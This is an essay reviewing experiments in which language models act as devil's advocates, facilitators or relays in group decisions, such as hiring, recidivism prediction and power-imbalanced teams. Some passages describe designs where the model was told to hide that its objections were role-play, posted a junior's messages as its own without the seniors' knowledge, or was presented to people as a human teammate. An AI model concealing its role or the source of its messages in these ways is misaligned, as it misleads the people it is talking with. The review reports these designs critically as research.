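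### A hiring committee with an artificial assistant

The most encouraging result comes from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 online groups of three people chose the best of three candidates for a professorship. Each candidate had ten ratings, for qualities such as teaching and citations, and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. For each candidate, every member saw four ratings that the whole group shared and two that the other members did not see.

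| Exceptional ratings | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first member's sheet | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| On the second member's sheet | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| On the third member's sheet | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| On all the sheets together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

This hidden profile is fairly mild, because the members start with three different favourites, one of which is right. But the second member has to hear about all three of A's other exceptional ratings before A overtakes B.

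Members discussed the candidates by text for at least five minutes and then voted separately, and everyone in the group received a bonus if all three chose A. Forty-six groups had no assistant. In another 46, each member had an assistant whose messages only that member could see, and in the remaining 46 the whole group shared one. The assistants ran on GPT-5 and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member to speak or play devil's advocate. They had access only to the ratings that members mentioned.

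All three members chose A in 15 of the groups without help (32.6 per cent) and in 26 of the groups for each kind of assistant (56.5 per cent). The difference between the groups without help and all the groups with an assistant is unlikely to be due to chance ($p = .009$).

The system checked for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each of the three interventions would be at that moment. If the highest rating was above 70, a second call to GPT-5 wrote the message in under 75 words. If somebody typed something in the meantime, the system discarded the message and started again. Devil's advocacy was meant to supply dissent when the group had none, so its rating went up when all three members agreed quickly, without exploring alternatives or raising objections. It went down when they were already disagreeing, had just started, had no concrete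 proposal to attack or had recently received an objection.

The prompt told the model to name the group's favourite, pick a rival and give strong reasons to choose it. Arguing for a rival goes beyond ordinary devil's advocacy. The prompt also told the model not to reveal what type of message it was sending. Members knew that the messages came from a machine, but the messages did not identify the objections as role-play, so some members may have taken them for the model's real assessment.

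### How much the objections contributed

Groups with an assistant could receive all three kinds of message, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the devil's advocate. An objection reached 56 per cent of members with a private assistant and 76 per cent of members with a shared one, yet both sets of groups did equally well. This hints that the objections weren't decisive, though private and shared messages may work differently. Comparing groups that received an objection with groups that didn't would not isolate the effect of objections, because the model objected mainly to groups that had agreed quickly. Researchers would have to switch off one kind of message at a time, as Babu and colleagues did with groups of models.

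The summaries are a strong rival explanation, and nearly every member with an assistant saw one. The prompt called for a count of each candidate's exceptional ratings so far, which is what the members needed to compare. Unlike most people who chair meetings, the shared assistant also had information about which member held the ratings for which qualities, though not the ratings themselves.

The assistants also made groups agree more often, which is an odd result for a critic to produce. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimity correspond to these numbers of groups:

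| | No help | Private assistants | Shared assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for A | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for B or C | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |

About two thirds of the unanimous groups were right, with or without an assistant. The main change was that far fewer groups with an assistant ended with a split vote. This would help a committee that has to agree, but some of the 23 split groups without an assistant may have had two votes for A, and would have chosen A under majority rule. Members' judgement could therefore have improved less than the jump from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent suggests.

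In 15 of the 26 successful groups with private assistants, at most one member had enough information to see that A was best. The same was true of only 6 of the 15 successful groups without help. Most of the extra successes with private assistants therefore came from groups that had not pooled the evidence. With the shared assistant, most of the extra successes came from groups in which at least two members could see that A was best, so the shared assistant seems to have worked more as the theory of hidden profiles would predict.

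A facilitator without a devil's advocate did less well in an earlier experiment. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose a host city for a sporting event. In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, but only 23 per cent of them chose the best city, compared with 31 per cent of the groups without help. The drop could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the facilitator improved the choice.

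The tasks in the two experiments differed too much to credit the devil's advocate with the difference in results. Every sheet in the city task favoured the same wrong option, so a typical group had nobody arguing for the right one. A group also did not need a unanimous vote to count as correct, so turning split votes into unanimous ones could not raise its score in the same way.

The city task does show where a critic might be useful. If the groups with GPT-4o had subtracted each city's bad points from its good ones, using only the facts they mentioned, 63 per cent would have chosen the best city. Many groups had mentioned enough facts to identify the best city and still chose another. An objection to the favourite might have made them reconsider those facts, but Alsobay and colleagues did not test this.

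### Opposing a program or opposing the group

An earlier experiment, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), tested devil's advocacy without summaries or nudges. Its 350 participants, in 120 groups, predicted whether real defendants had reoffended within two years. Each member made a prediction alone and then saw the prediction of a computer program called RiskComp. After a discussion, members could change their predictions, and the majority decided. RiskComp was right in 66 per cent of test cases, but in only 48 per cent of those involving Black defendants with few earlier offences, because the researchers had deliberately left such people out of its training data.

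The critic was GPT-3.5-turbo, and the researchers told participants that it would play devil's advocate. It opposed either the majority's first prediction or RiskComp's prediction, depending on the group. It either asked three short questions at the start or stayed in the discussion and replied whenever a member defended the prediction it opposed. These variations made four conditions, and groups in a fifth condition had no critic.

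Of the four critics, only the one that kept arguing against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, or roughly half a case out of the eight that each group judged. The evidence for it is weak ($p = .047$). If none of the critics had a real effect and the four tests were independent, at least one would still produce a result this strong nearly one time in five. The gain also came mainly from the kinds of defendant RiskComp had been trained on, rather than from those on whom it was least reliable, where a sceptic would have been most useful.

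Neither of the critics that opposed the majority made a significant difference. Chiang and colleagues suggest that their objections may have been unconvincing, or may have lowered people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Discussions were indeed shorter when the interactive critic opposed the majority than when it opposed RiskComp. People may find it easier to accept an objection to a program, because nobody in the group has to admit a mistake. The critic was also clumsy by current standards, sometimes repeating itself or asking about information that the files didn't contain.

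The groups that argued with the critic of RiskComp were the most accurate, but their members rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than members of groups without a critic did (3.8 versus 4.4 on a five-point scale). Schweiger and colleagues saw a similar mismatch in their 1986 experiment, so using a language model as the critic evidently did not remove the discomfort of arguing.

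### A junior among three seniors

A machine's objections might still help a person who disagrees but is afraid to say so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". Each group chose an employee to promote and a contractor to hire. Seniors had instructions to protect the firm's stability, and juniors to prove themselves with a bold choice, so the junior usually disagreed with everyone else. The seniors also decided whether the junior deserved a bonus. Each group made one of its two choices without help and the other with GPT-4o questioning the emerging majority view about every eight messages.

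Juniors and seniors were both more satisfied with the discussion and the decision when the critic was present. The juniors' satisfaction with the decision rose from 4.1 to 5.0 on a seven-point scale. Their *psychological safety*, the feeling that they could disagree without suffering for it, rose from 3.7 to 4.1, which may be due to chance. One junior said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Asch's subjects felt much the same relief when they had a partner. The tasks had no right answer, so the results can't show whether the groups made better decisions.

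*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups, which seem to include the original 12. The juniors' psychological safety with the critic has the same average and standard deviation in both papers, so the two should count as one test of machine counterarguments. In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the model private messages. The model reworded these and posted them as its own, mixed in with its counterarguments, without the seniors' knowledge. The researchers expected this to protect the juniors, but it made the juniors feel worse.

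| Estimated change in juniors' ratings, on a seven-point scale | Counterarguments only | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | −0.01 | −1.40 |
| Feeling marginalised | −0.53 | +0.96 |
| Influence | +0.43 | −1.24 |
| Satisfaction with the decision | +1.17 | −0.63 |

The interviews suggest why. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the seniors ignored the model's own points, but when the model relayed the junior's argument, the junior had to watch them ignore it and could not claim it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion while writing to the model, then wait up to eight messages for their point to appear.

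The relay is almost Nemeth's experiment in reverse, because listeners heard a person's own objection as a machine's and felt free to disregard it. The evidence is limited, because nobody compared the same argument with and without the junior's name on it, and only 12 juniors used the relay. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of using a model to speak for someone who lacks power. Final decisions across the experiment followed the seniors' preference about 80 per cent of the time.

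Hiding that the critic is a machine does not look like a good remedy. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports on teams in which people did not know that some of their teammates were AI. Adding a contrarian AI to a team of two people lowered psychological safety and the quality of discussion compared with all-human teams, while adding a supportive AI improved the discussion. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) describes a similar design, in which the researchers told 224 students only that they would work with "two other online students". People who mistake a contrarian model for a person may take its objections personally, but this explanation is a guess, because neither design compares the same messages with and without the disguise.

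### Do the objections harden opinions?

Nemeth found bolstering by counting participants' thoughts. None of these experiments with language models repeated that count, so none directly tests whether a machine has the same effect as her devil's advocate. But some participants clearly did more than defend their first ideas.

The best example comes from people working alone. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, 45 design students drafted changes to a website where residents report potholes and similar problems. Fifteen then reviewed their drafts unaided, fifteen followed written steps for considering who might object, and fifteen received two rounds of four objections from an agent built on GPT-4.1. The agent objected on behalf of people such as city staff and elderly residents, in a deliberately hostile tone, and the students who received the objections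 knew that an AI had written them.

Students with the agent edited 1.9 ideas on average, compared with 0.5 among those who reviewed their drafts unaided. One student deleted two features that favoured the website's most active users after the agent warned that it could become a popularity contest. Students who followed the written steps edited 1.6 ideas, not significantly fewer than those with the agent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having to think about objections, whoever or whatever raises them. This may also be true of the business experiments.

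Students also showed signs of resistance. In all three conditions, they reported little change in the overall direction of their designs, at around 3 on a seven-point scale. The agent's users could mark decisions as closed to further criticism, and 11 of the 15 did this with existing ideas. This resembles the defensiveness that Nemeth found, although a designer also has to stop reopening questions at some point. Several students felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested" against the agent, though nobody judged whether the designs had improved. That confidence could be a more serious problem than stubbornness, since an idea that survives invented objections may still fail with real residents.

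The results for groups are harder to reconcile with the claim that role-played dissent *only* hardens opinions. If the objections in the hiring task made people hold more firmly to their favourites, the summaries and nudges must have outweighed that effect. That is possible, but the RiskComp critic had no summaries or nudges to help it, and its groups became slightly more accurate, if anything. The critics that opposed the majority fit Nemeth's view better, since they failed to improve decisions. However, a group can remain unpersuaded by an objection without becoming more certain, and accuracy in these groups did not detectably fall.

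The seniors mostly describe ignoring the machine. This also differs from bolstering, because people who stop listening have no reason to invent new arguments for their side. One senior said it had been a useful trigger at first but that they tended to ignore it as the discussion went on. People may stop paying attention to a critic that speaks after every eighth message, whatever the group is doing. Córdova and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by having the model object only when agreement came too easily.
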